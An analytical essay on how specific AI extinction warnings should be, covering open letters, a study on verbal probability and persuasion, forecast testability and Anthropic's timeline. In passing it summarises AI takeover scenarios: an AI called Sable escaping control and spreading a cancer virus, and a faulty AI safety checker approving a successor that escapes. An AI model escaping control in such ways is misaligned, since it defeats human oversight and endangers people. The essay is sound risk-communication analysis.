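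More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the one-sentence statement, including the heads of three leading AI companies. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people had signed a longer letter from the Future of Life Institute, another AI nonprofit, asking for a six-month pause on training the largest models. Few of them worked at the leading labs. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but he signed the later statement, which gave no technical detail and did not ask for a pause. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail suited the companies, because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next.

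According to its introduction, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was also meant to "open up discussion" and create common knowledge, so that worried experts would know that others were worried too. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared discussing it would harm their careers. A detailed scenario would have made the taboo harder to break, since anyone who doubted one step might have refused to sign.

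The list of names under a warning shows that people are worried, but not that they have the same worry or good reasons for it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign next to someone who puts it at 50%.

### Thirty words on a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that people could build superintelligence "safely and controllably". Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* lists signatories as different as Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump aide Steve Bannon and the rapper will.i.am. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Later that month the institute reported more than 65,000 signatures in *Over 65,000 Sign to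 Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

The new statement was only eight words longer than the old one, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed in 2023, did not sign this time. Few people from the leading labs had signed the request for a pause either. Three letters are weak evidence, and a lot happened between them, but the companies' leaders seem to have signed the 2023 statement mainly because it required nothing of them, and its brevity probably mattered less.

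The 2025 statement came with a short introduction listing possible harms, which ranged from "human economic obsolescence" and lost freedoms to extinction, as reported by Turning Point USA, a conservative student organisation. Signatories didn't have to agree on which harms worried them, because a ban would prevent any harm that requires superintelligence.

The statement doesn't explain how superintelligence would cause harm, which will make it harder to decide later whether to lift the ban. Scientists need some idea of what could go wrong before they can agree that a project will be safe. The statement also doesn't settle which AI systems would count as steps towards superintelligence, so two signatories could disagree about whether a company had already broken the ban.

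### A book that is sure of the ending

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques, every person on Earth will die. They are specific about the outcome and nearly certain of it, but they give no date and don't commit to a particular way it would happen. The title also leaves out the condition about current techniques.

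| Warning | Outcome | Probability | Date | Path | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement | Extinction | None | None | None | Make the risk a global priority |
| 2025 statement | Several harms, including extinction | None | None | None | Ban superintelligence until two conditions hold |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Everyone dies | Near certainty, if people use current techniques | None | One story, offered as an example | An international ban |

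Yudkowsky and Soares defend this combination by separating easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. Yudkowsky has long made the same point with chess. If you play a program far better than you, you can predict that you'll lose without being able to predict its moves.

These comparisons show that someone could know the ending without knowing the path, but not that Yudkowsky and Soares do. We are sure about ice because we have all seen it melt, and about chess because programs have beaten people in a huge number of games with fixed rules. Nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with humanity. It might begin with very few resources, or need experiments that take years. The book's claim therefore depends on its premises that training gives AIs goals nobody chose, that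 people wouldn't survive the pursuit of most such goals, and that a much smarter AI would get its way.

The middle of the book tells a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes its makers' control, spreads a virus that causes cancer and eventually brings about human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as only one way things could go, so by their own account its details are incidental.

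Several prominent reviewers still criticized the main claim. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that the book relied on a weak analogy with evolution, assumed a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and equated imperfect alignment with catastrophic misalignment. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, thought the case depended on AI improving extremely fast and that the book barely argued for this. In *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker complained that the book had no scientific case for its claims. Scott Alexander, who had worked on *AI 2027*, was much more sympathetic to the conclusion, but found the story less convincing than the argument.

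A handful of reviews can't show how most readers reacted, but they do suggest that a story distracts critics less when the authors label it as an example and surround it with an argument. The story may even have helped critics find an essential premise. Because Sable becomes dangerous after a sudden breakthrough, a reader can see how much the authors rely on the kind of jump that MacAskill and Collier doubted.

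### Alarm with nothing to act on

The main complaint about general warnings is that they frighten people without telling them what to do. An AI investor complained to Nielsen that "the doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad". A minister can't tell from the 2023 statement whether to inspect data centres, regulate companies that sell synthetic DNA or keep AI away from weapons. Hendrycks said he hoped the statement would inspire more thought about policies, which is reasonable, but he was also admitting that it didn't include any.

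The complaint is less fair to the other two warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares are quite precise about what they want, and suggest that nobody should be allowed more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) describes two very different routes to extinction: a sudden takeover like those in *AI 2027* and the book, and a gradual loss of human influence. The essay recommends the same international ban for both.

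A warning can justify action without describing how the harm would happen, but the action has to be broad. A government that wants to let companies continue and make their work safer needs to know which failures to guard against. Without that knowledge, it can only do very little or stop a great deal, and stopping a great deal is very expensive if the warning is wrong.

### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

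Nielsen thinks some of the vagueness is unavoidable. He describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to argue well about the risk from superintelligence. He also dislikes P(doom) because the outcome depends on people's choices.

The most direct way to prove that something could cause extinction is to describe how to do it, and the argument gets stronger with every step you fill in. But publishing working instructions makes extinction more likely. Responsible people will therefore keep the best evidence to themselves, and critics will see only vague arguments and dismiss them. Nielsen's example is a cheap recipe for an antimatter bomb. He understands why the investor was frustrated, but thinks this vagueness is "something to celebrate and preserve".

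If he is right, the absence of a published recipe is only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a workable recipe exists. If there is a 90% chance that somebody would have found and published such a recipe by now, the lack of a published one should lower your confidence to about 9%. If secrecy and difficulty reduce that chance to 20%, your confidence should fall only to about 44%.

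The risk that details could help someone destroy the world is a good reason to leave out laboratory instructions, but it applies to only a small part of most warnings. Explaining how a company might fail to notice that its AI is lying would help the company more than it would help anyone destroy the world. Vitalik Buterin could argue at length about the bioweapon in *AI 2027* even though *AI 2027* never explained how to make one.

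People can also check dangerous details in private. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. His colleagues on the bomb project could check this because he had named a physical process. They did the calculations in secret and concluded that the reaction would lose energy too quickly to spread.

A convincing warning may lead people to prevent the catastrophe it predicts, so the best warnings are the least likely to come true. In Nielsen's example, if someone in the early 1940s had proved that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. He also thinks climate fears partly explain why renewable energy has typically grown by about 15% a year, compared with a few percent at most for fossil fuels.

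This paradox does not excuse vagueness. If a convincing warning can prevent a disaster, the speaker should make it as convincing as possible. But speakers may be tempted to take credit for every quiet decade. The remedy is to say in advance what causes the danger. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Other scientists later found a hole in the ozone layer and traced it to those gases, which showed that the warning was right even though it helped to prevent the worst. Governments restricted the gases, and the layer began to recover.

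Paul Ehrlich could not defend his prediction of famines in the same way. Farmers in India were already planting the new kinds of wheat when he published *The Population Bomb* in 1968, so the book can't be the reason the wheat was introduced there.

If people can work out every step of a plan, then by definition the plan doesn't require superhuman intelligence. A detailed story will therefore always leave out the plans that only a superintelligence could find, which are supposed to be what makes it special. Nielsen describes this limit with a phrase from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, "an opaque wall across the future".

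How detailed a warning can be depends largely on what counts as detail, since people can describe a step without being able to carry it out. No human could work as a huge number of sped-up copies, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, but a reader can still ask whether there would be enough computing power to run them. Nielsen also says people can foresee some of a superintelligence's limits, because it couldn't break the laws of physics. He expects experiments to remain a bottleneck in fields such as medicine, since even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't tell anyone how the human body happened to evolve.

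This paradox is the easiest to abuse. If a critic shows that one path wouldn't work, the speaker can reply that a real superintelligence would think of something better. Someone who says this about every path, and won't name any other evidence that would change their mind, has made their claim untestable. Nielsen points out that sceptics face a similar difficulty, because they can't rule out paths nobody has thought of. Both sides do better to argue about the premises, such as whether intelligence alone gives an AI that much power.

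Nielsen shows how to do this without publishing anything dangerous. He asks whether there is a simple recipe that would let a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare destroy the world. This is a question about physics and existing technology, so nobody has to assume anything about AI to discuss it. If such "recipes for ruin" exist, we can then ask:

- whether a superintelligence could find them;
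- whether safeguards would stop people from getting them out of it;
- whether anyone who got hold of one would want to use it and be able to.

A strong reason for optimism about just one of these questions is enough to make this route to extinction unlikely. For example, people have long argued about ice-nine, an invented form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. One rebuttal is that the molecules in the oceans have been in so many arrangements that ice-nine would have formed by now if it could exist. Nielsen answers that this makes ice-nine unlikely to form by chance but is very little evidence about whether somebody could design it. The exchange is useful even though the claim is very general and neither side had to explain how to make ice-nine.

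### When people want to persuade, they choose words

Some vagueness is less respectable. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) tested whether people prefer words to numbers when they want to persuade someone.

In their first experiment, 500 Americans each saw roughly what share of the balls in a box were red and sent a message about it to one of 500 others, who had to guess the chance of drawing a red ball. About half of the senders wrote one message with a number, such as "66 percent", and another with a word from a list, such as "probable", then chose which they would rather send. The rest chose between a number and a ten-point range. The experimenters varied whether senders were more likely to win a bonus if the receiver guessed accurately, high or low. Each sender wrote eight pairs of messages.

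The second experiment involved 145 social scientists, most of them professors, and 66 government policymakers from five countries. Each researcher described results from two real studies, such as how much a letter increased health insurance enrollment. Some tried to give the policymaker an accurate picture. The others imagined that they wanted a government grant or policymakers' attention, and were more likely to win a bonus if the policymaker guessed that the effect was large.

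| Senders and their choice | When they wanted accuracy | When they wanted to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| General public, words over a number | 14% | 35% (high guess), 40% (low guess) |
| General public, a range over a number | 22% | 51% (high guess), 54% (low guess) |
| Researchers, words over a number | 13% | 41% |

After statistical adjustments, wanting to persuade made the public 25 percentage points more likely to choose words, and the researchers 29 points more likely.

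Thaler and colleagues measured how far a word strayed from the truth by asking people what number others would attach to it. When members of the public wanted to persuade, about half of their pairs of verbal and numerical estimates contained no exaggeration of more than three percentage points. They exaggerated in both formats in 22% of pairs and only in the words in 28%, but hardly ever only in the number. Many people would apparently rather not write "66 percent" when the truth is 57%, but don't mind writing "probable" because they can tell themselves it is true.

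The extra exaggeration came from the people who preferred words. Among them, the gap between messages meant to raise a guess and messages meant to lower it was 10.5 points wider in words than in numbers. Researchers who wanted to persuade reported numbers 13% larger than their colleagues did, and chose words that implied effects 49% larger. They moved from words like "small" and "modest" to words like "considerable" and "substantial", but rarely went as far as "enormous". They were also more likely to choose words over numbers when the real effect was small.

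The receivers didn't protect themselves. They guessed 22.7 points higher when the sender wanted a high guess than when the sender wanted a low one. When senders wanted to persuade, guesses based on numbers were off by an average of 12.9 points, and guesses based on words by 26.1. When senders wanted accuracy, the average errors were only 2.5 and 8.7 points, respectively.

Half of the receivers knew what their sender stood to gain, but this made little difference. They may have corrected slightly for the sender's incentive when the message was in numbers (p = 0.097), but there was no sign that they did so when it was in words. They would have done better if they had shifted their guesses by about six points for numbers and 16 for words. They did notice that words were less informative. Only 17% rated a message in words "very informative", compared with 72% for numbers.

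The policymakers guessed effects 22% larger when the researcher was trying to persuade them, though nobody had told them which researchers were doing so. Words may have misled them more than numbers did, but that comparison rests on only 57 guesses and the difference could be due to chance.

A researcher who says "a serious risk" instead of "10%" may have no number they trust, rather than be exaggerating. Going by the second experiment, if you think a researcher is equally likely to be informing you or trying to persuade you, hearing words instead of a number should make you about 76% confident that they are trying to persuade. But the senders in these experiments had seen the right answer, or something very close to it, so they could always have given a precise number. Nobody has seen the right answer about human extinction, so the 76% figure may not apply to warnings about it.

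A campaigner may have an incentive to call the risk "grave", just as a company with AI to sell has an incentive to call it "remote", and a listener should make some allowance for both.

A briefing from the University of Warwick suggests giving words and numbers together. In the earlier volcano experiment, a number in brackets did little for an expert's reputation once the unlikely event had happened. The number still seems worth adding, to keep listeners from reading too much into the word.

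### Do general claims escape examination?

Many people agree with general warnings about AI. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. Turning Point USA reported that in a later poll by the Future of Life Institute, only 5% of American adults supported fast, unregulated development of superintelligence. These polls measure opinion, but people can answer a poll or sign a statement without examining an argument.

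Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026), while a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Fortune attributed the difference to the later warning's reach and the political moment, and "not obviously the argument." The later warning got more attention, but there is no sign that the claim had become better supported.

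The 2023 statement contained no argument to attack, so critics attacked its priorities and its signatories. The linguist Emily Bender said people should worry about the real harms companies were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Meyer feared a moral panic and questioned the motives of the companies' leaders. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* was also sceptical, as its title shows.

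Most of these criticisms are relevant. The statement was a claim about priorities, so Bender answered it directly when she said other harms should come first. Motives also matter, because the signatories offered their names instead of reasons. If a company's leader signed mainly to make the company's products sound powerful, that signature is weaker evidence. Hendrycks avoided objections to small details, but he also made the signatories the main thing left to examine.

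Other people examined the general claim. Nielsen recommended three short pieces from before the statement. The scientists Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in one that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, and that an AI wouldn't have it simply by being intelligent. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, questioned in another whether advanced AIs would single-mindedly pursue goals, and whether slightly wrong values would be disastrous. She also asked why similar reasoning wouldn't show that powerful corporations must already have destroyed us. Krueger wrote the third, which listed the rules of thumb that lead sensible people to dismiss the subject. None of these writers needed a detailed scenario to attack, and two of the pieces came from people who take the risk seriously.

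Nielsen was still surprised that he couldn't find a sceptical work as deep as the best books warning of the risks. He thought sceptics often treated it as obvious that the risks were ordinary, or relied on ridicule. One reason for the gap may be that few people want to write a whole book arguing that no disaster is coming.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor partly filled that gap in April 2025 with a long essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people have many ways to control AI systems without perfecting the systems' goals. If they are right, the claims in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the takeover in *AI 2027* are both much less likely, whatever the timeline.

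General claims therefore do get some scrutiny, but mostly from specialists, and mostly when someone has written down the premises, as Yudkowsky and Soares did. The audience at Soares's Harvard event could hear the thesis and the objections together. Most people who saw Coxon's post on a phone probably never came across Grace's objections or Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

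## How to choose the level of detail

Specialists could examine the general case for AI risk once someone had written down its premises. Other audiences need more or less detail, depending on what they have to decide, what the evidence supports and how serious the consequences of a visible mistake would be.

A detail is most useful when it could change what the listener does. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. It is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 1%, the cost divided by the damage, so a government deciding whether to pay doesn't need to know if the risk is 10% or 30%. If the measure costs $20 billion, the threshold is 20%, and the government does need to know. Nobody can put a sensible price on extinction, but cheap precautions still need much less precise warnings than expensive ones.

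The evidence limits how much a speaker can honestly say. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei (2026) describes how this affected Anthropic, the company he runs. In 2023 and 2024 it seemed clear that AI might one day help make biological weapons or misbehave in ways that threatened humanity, but less clear what form these risks would take or how to test for them. Detailed laws could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic instead asked for transparency, which would require companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks had become definite enough for binding rules, and wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft.

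That order makes sense, because a general warning is a good reason to gather information and a specific warning is a good reason for a specific rule. It also suits a company that would have to obey the rules. But it works only if the danger becomes clear early enough for lawmakers to respond. Amodei himself doubts that it will, and worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

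A mistake does more harm when many people rely on the speaker without checking, as they do with the IPCC, or when the action the speaker recommends depends on the detail that is wrong. But a speaker who withholds a date they believe in, for fear of being wrong, leaves other people less time to prepare.

### A reason to care and a reason to act

The online discussion that produced Alice and Bob was about whether newcomers should hear a general or a specific argument first. The post's author and the main critic agreed that general arguments are the most likely to be correct, since they assume the least. But the critic objected that general arguments don't help people find a solution. For example, people who know that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth can try to emit less, take the gases out of the air or find another way to cool the planet. They would have no obvious remedy if they knew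 only that humans had probably damaged the climate. The critic thought people should mainly hear specific arguments, even though those are weaker, if the aim is to get them working on solutions.

The author replied that most newcomers haven't yet decided whether to care. If they first hear about one particular failure and find it implausible, they may dismiss the whole subject. So the author wanted to separate "why should I care?" from "if I do care, what should I do?", and to answer the first question with the strongest general argument.

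The critic replied with the story of Alice and Bob, in which Alice answers each of the two questions about a different problem. The author then limited the defence to arguments too general to point to any particular action.

Separating the two questions is fair only if Bob can agree that AI matters a great deal and still say that Alice's project looks useless. The critic also pointed out that general arguments can be useful, since someone who knows that the Earth is warming, but not why, has a reason to look for the cause. A general warning may therefore be enough to recruit researchers, who will work out for themselves what could go wrong, but it is a poor basis for winning support for a particular law.

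### Testing a policy with a story

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, argues that anyone who proposes an AI policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. Failing to write one is a "big red flag". Writing one doesn't prove that the policy is good, but it's reasonable to ask for one, just as it's reasonable to ask a builder for a blueprint before awarding a contract.

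The team gives several examples of what writing a story can reveal about a proposal. A call for democratic, multinational development of AGI may turn out to express only approval of democracy. Retraining programmes helped workers through earlier waves of automation, but in a story where AI can do all office work, the writer has to decide where the displaced workers go and how long AIs take to learn the manual jobs too. People who want to "beat China" to AGI have to decide what the United States would do next. It might sabotage Chinese projects, share the technology or simply enjoy a year of fast growth.

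The team also tests the idea of making AI companies legally liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, which it isn't sure it can trust, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit does little to change that decision. The team accepts that liability might work much better in a story about criminals misusing AI. The team and supporters of liability would then be arguing about which danger is more likely, which is more useful than arguing about liability in general.

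For example, the team wanted the United States and China in its next scenario to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder. While writing, it realized that neither country could properly check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology needed to do so didn't exist. The team went back and added a crash programme to develop that technology, and also changed its real policy priorities.

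The team acknowledges that detailed stories have drawbacks. Readers can't tell which parts the writers are sure of, since it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalizes AGI "with 38% probability". They also can't tell which details are essential, so debates can get stuck on minor ones. The team recommends footnotes and supplements, but *AI 2027* had plenty of both, and people still argued about its date. Writers can also grow more confident just because they have written so much, or plan too closely around a single future.

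In the AI Futures Project comments, readers raised two further problems. One pointed out that leaders don't always follow their incentives, and gave Donald Trump's tariffs as an example. The reply was that a plan can depend on a leader acting irrationally if its author gives a reason to expect it. Another reader thought many stories assume that somebody has the authority to order and enforce a pause. If nobody does, the policy fails however well the rest of the story works. That seems right, so a policy story needs details about institutions that a warning could leave out.

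Writers usually avoid fixing on one future by describing several. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, has five scenarios, which combine six major uncertainties in different ways. GO-Science left out any new action by the British government so that officials could add their own policies and see how they might perform. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* reports that departments should also use the scenarios to plan for shocks and challenge orthodox thinking. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also has five, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. An official who finds one of them implausible can still test a policy against the other four.

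But several stories can mislead people too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that when experts worked through many detailed futures for a country, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes could add up to well over 100%. Each story made its own ending seem more likely. A simple correction is to sort the possible outcomes into groups that don't overlap, add a "something else" group, and make the probabilities total 100%. GO-Science's scenarios can't be used this way as they stand, because the real future may include parts of all five. No trial seems to have shown that policies tested against stories turn out better than others, either. The case for the method rests on persuasive examples, such as the missing verification technology, but the team chose them itself.

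### Probability words with numbers beside them

Two large organizations have official meanings for words like "likely". The IPCC has one scale, and a 2015 directive gives US intelligence analysts another.

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain, or almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
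| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely, or almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

An intelligence analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely", but the IPCC would call it "about as likely as not", so readers can't be expected to guess what a writer means by these terms.

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's scale of probability phrases. In 2009 they gave 223 people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the authors meant. The answers often differed a lot from the official meanings. A much larger study in 2014, covering 24 countries and 17 languages, found that people took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their answers were more accurate when the sentence itself included the numerical range.

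In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues found something similar for the intelligence scale. They showed 924 people statements in one of four formats. Interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time when the statements used words alone, and 66% of the time when the numerical range followed the phrase in brackets. Letting people open a table of definitions, or see the range by pointing at the phrase, didn't help much. It is therefore better to put the number in the sentence, because few readers will look it up.

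Official probability terms are less suitable for extinction risks. On the intelligence scale, a 10% chance that everyone dies is "very unlikely", which sounds reassuring. The IPCC's lowest category covers both a 1 in 200 risk and a 1 in a million risk. Someone warning of a catastrophe would do better to write "about a 10% chance" than "very unlikely".

Both organizations also separate likelihood from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. Someone warning about AI could do the same by writing, "I put the risk at about 10%, with low confidence, because there are no past cases and well-informed people disagree." But confidence ratings are easy to abuse. The InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC in 2010 and found that some authors had been able to claim "high confidence" by making statements too vague to refute.

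### Saying in advance what would count against the claim

One way to prevent this is to say beforehand what would change your mind. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from mid-2025, proposes that a whole community do this. It suggests that if the situation in January 2028 feels "basically like it does today", people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. The post likens this to a "stop loss order", an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls too far. Its author suspects that some of the dread about AI comes from people's own emotional distress, which would make the danger seem to keep growing whatever happened.

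The main objection was that 2028 was too early. One reader said most people they knew with fairly short timelines expected AGI between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would not refute about 80% of registered predictions. Another suggested 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power should have slowed by then. Kokotajlo's median at the time was the end of 2028, so he had more at stake in the original date than most.

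Another reader made a more important point, that if little changes by 2028, this is evidence that superintelligence will take longer but little evidence about how dangerous it will be. The obvious test of the danger would be to build it without solving the safety problem, which the reader compared to "pulling the trigger to see if the gun is loaded". The reader also named some reassuring signs that would be safer to look for, such as the first superintelligences needing huge amounts of computing power, which would give people more time to adapt, or progress in AI algorithms slowing down even though AI coding tools were everywhere.

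The author was right to want a test before the result was known, but "basically like it does today" leaves too much room for argument, and the test was for the wrong claim. A useful commitment states the claim, the observation that would test it and how much the speaker would change their estimate in response. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of losing control of AI by 2036. They think serious but smaller failures have an 80% chance of appearing by 2029 if the world is heading for that disaster, and a 40% chance if it isn't. Their estimate should rise to about 18% if such failures appear and fall to about 4% if none do. Writing down both figures beforehand keeps the speaker from treating the failures as proof or dismissing their absence.

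Regular updates also help. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's site, one reader told Kokotajlo that he had given everyone a year, "maybe two". Kokotajlo replied that the team had never claimed to be that sure. The reader answered that plenty of other people had the same impression, and suggested a front-page tracker showing how the forecast was changing. The tracker is a good idea because people are less likely to see a change as a retraction if they know the forecast changes every few months.

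### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

In a March 2025 announcement of its advice to the White House, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and use a computer in all the ways a person can. They would work on complex tasks for days or weeks with little help, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. The forecast gives a precise date and a fairly detailed outcome, but the company didn't say how likely it was.

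Anthropic's other statements differ in how firmly they predict when powerful AI will arrive. In the submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". But it also stated without qualification that such technology "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. The announcement cited an essay by Amodei, who had said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

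In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 testable. He inferred that powerful AI should be able to do nearly all AI research without people, most remote scientific work at a typical company or laboratory, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. By his test, the prediction fails if AIs are obviously incapable of all this at the start of July 2027. Greenblatt gave it a 6% chance of coming true, which he still found very concerning, and credited Anthropic for making a prediction at all.

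Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, though some of its wording suggested more and some suggested less. The probability it meant affects how much a missed forecast should count against it. If a reader starts with equal confidence in Anthropic and Greenblatt, and powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, the reader's confidence in Anthropic should fall from 50% to 44% if the company meant 25%, to 35% if it meant 50%, and to 21% if it meant 75%.

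Greenblatt also worked backwards from Anthropic's forecast to find what people should see along the way if it was right. AI would make research engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026 and five times by September. By December, it would do virtually all their work. Greenblatt himself expected a boost of only about 1.75 times by the end of the year. These checkpoints have been hard to score. Informal polls at Anthropic, in which staff reported boosts of up to 12 times, suggest that progress was ahead of the September checkpoint. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.3 times from OpenAI's survey is lower than even Greenblatt expected, although the survey asked different questions at a different company.

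In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years, which Fortune (2026) called possibly his most explicit prediction yet. In June he wrote that powerful AI was "likely" if the trends behind recent progress lasted another year or two. The first statement allows dates as late as January 2028, and the second as late as June 2028. Because he gave no probabilities, readers can't tell whether he had changed his forecast or restated it more loosely.

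As of early December 2026, the prediction is still open. Late 2026 is almost over, but Greenblatt's deadline is seven months away. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as last year. This makes an early arrival more plausible than it looked when Greenblatt wrote. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher, a somewhat lower bar, ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028.

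On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Pre-training, the first main stage, will not start until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). That leaves little time for the new model to fulfil the prediction, although Anthropic could still improve its existing models and another company could fulfil it first.

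The delay also gives Anthropic a possible excuse. If powerful AI arrives in August 2027, the company can fairly say that its forecast would have been nearly right without the pause, but a six-week delay would explain almost none of the error if it arrives in 2029. Forecasters can avoid this argument by stating their assumptions at the start, as the AI Futures Project did when it said its November forecast assumed no deliberate slowdown.

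### One claim for three readers

Suppose a researcher worries that companies will let AIs check whether new AIs are safe, and that a faulty checker will approve a faulty successor. She thinks there is about a 10% chance that, by the end of 2036, this will lead to a disaster that kills at least a million people. This example shows how one warning can change for different readers.

She might tell a voter:

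> AI companies may soon rely on AIs to decide whether the next AIs are safe. If those AIs get it wrong, we could lose control of one that goes on to kill millions of people. I think there's about a one in ten chance of this in the next ten years. You can ask your candidates whether they would require independent checks.

She might tell a legislator:

> This bill would make companies pay independent testers to repeat their safety tests before using a new model to check other models. It is meant to stop a faulty AI from approving a faulty successor, and would do little about criminals who misuse AI. I put the risk at about 10% over ten years, but the bill would be worth its cost even if the risk were 1%.

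And she might tell a forecaster:

> I give a 10% chance (plausible range 3% to 25%) that by 31 December 2036 a faulty AI approved by another AI escapes its developer's control and kills at least a million people within a year. I would lower my estimate below 5% if independent testers could find nearly all planted faults by the end of 2029. I will update the forecast every January.

| Reader | Likely criticism | What it would change |
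|---|---|---|
| Voter | "Losing control" could mean anything | She should explain the term, but the risk stays the same |
| Voter | Companies will never rely on AIs for safety checks | The warning loses its main reason |
| Legislator | The bill doesn't cover foreign companies | The bill gets weaker, but the risk stays the same |
| Legislator | Independent testers couldn't find these faults either | The bill gets weaker, and the risk may be higher |
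| Forecaster | A million deaths is an arbitrary cut-off | Very little, if the forecast is similar for half a million |
| Forecaster | There is no good reason to say 10% instead of 1% | The forecast, and possibly the case for the bill |

All three versions give the same cause, probability and period, so a critic who shows that AIs won't be checking other AIs has an argument against all three. If the researcher had told voters about robots and legislators about safety tests, she would have repeated Alice's mistake with a larger audience.

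### Evasion and crying wolf

The researcher didn't give voters her plausible range or her plans for updates, because they didn't need either to decide how to vote. Leaving out the faulty checkers would have been evasive, because voters would then have had no supporting reason to examine. A speaker can also fairly leave out something they don't know, or instructions that would help an attacker. A good test of an omission is whether the speaker would answer if someone asked about it. Another sign of evasion is a claim that gets more general each time a critic answers it. Speakers have to watch for this in themselves, because people often choose vague words when they want to persuade.

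People who leave dates out of their warnings often do so to avoid being accused of crying wolf. In late 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose said AI safety advocates had this problem because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". But the accusation requires a false alarm, and the best-known warnings from 2023 didn't say that existing systems would end the world. Geoffrey Hinton said that year that AI might become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043. One writer asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed and received none that qualified, though fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many were probably sympathetic. Sceptics can still fairly complain that a forecast nobody can check for 20 years gives them little reason to trust it now.

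False alarms can do harm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that tornadoes killed more people in places where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. People hear tornado warnings often enough to learn how reliable they are. They can't learn this about warnings of extinction, but they can about forecasts that AGI will arrive by a certain year, and each failed forecast may make the next less convincing.

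Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, blames a backlash partly on sensationalist people who called for extreme action in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify it. His own company could provoke a similar reaction if the date by which it expects powerful AI passes without it, especially among people who took "we expect" as a promise.

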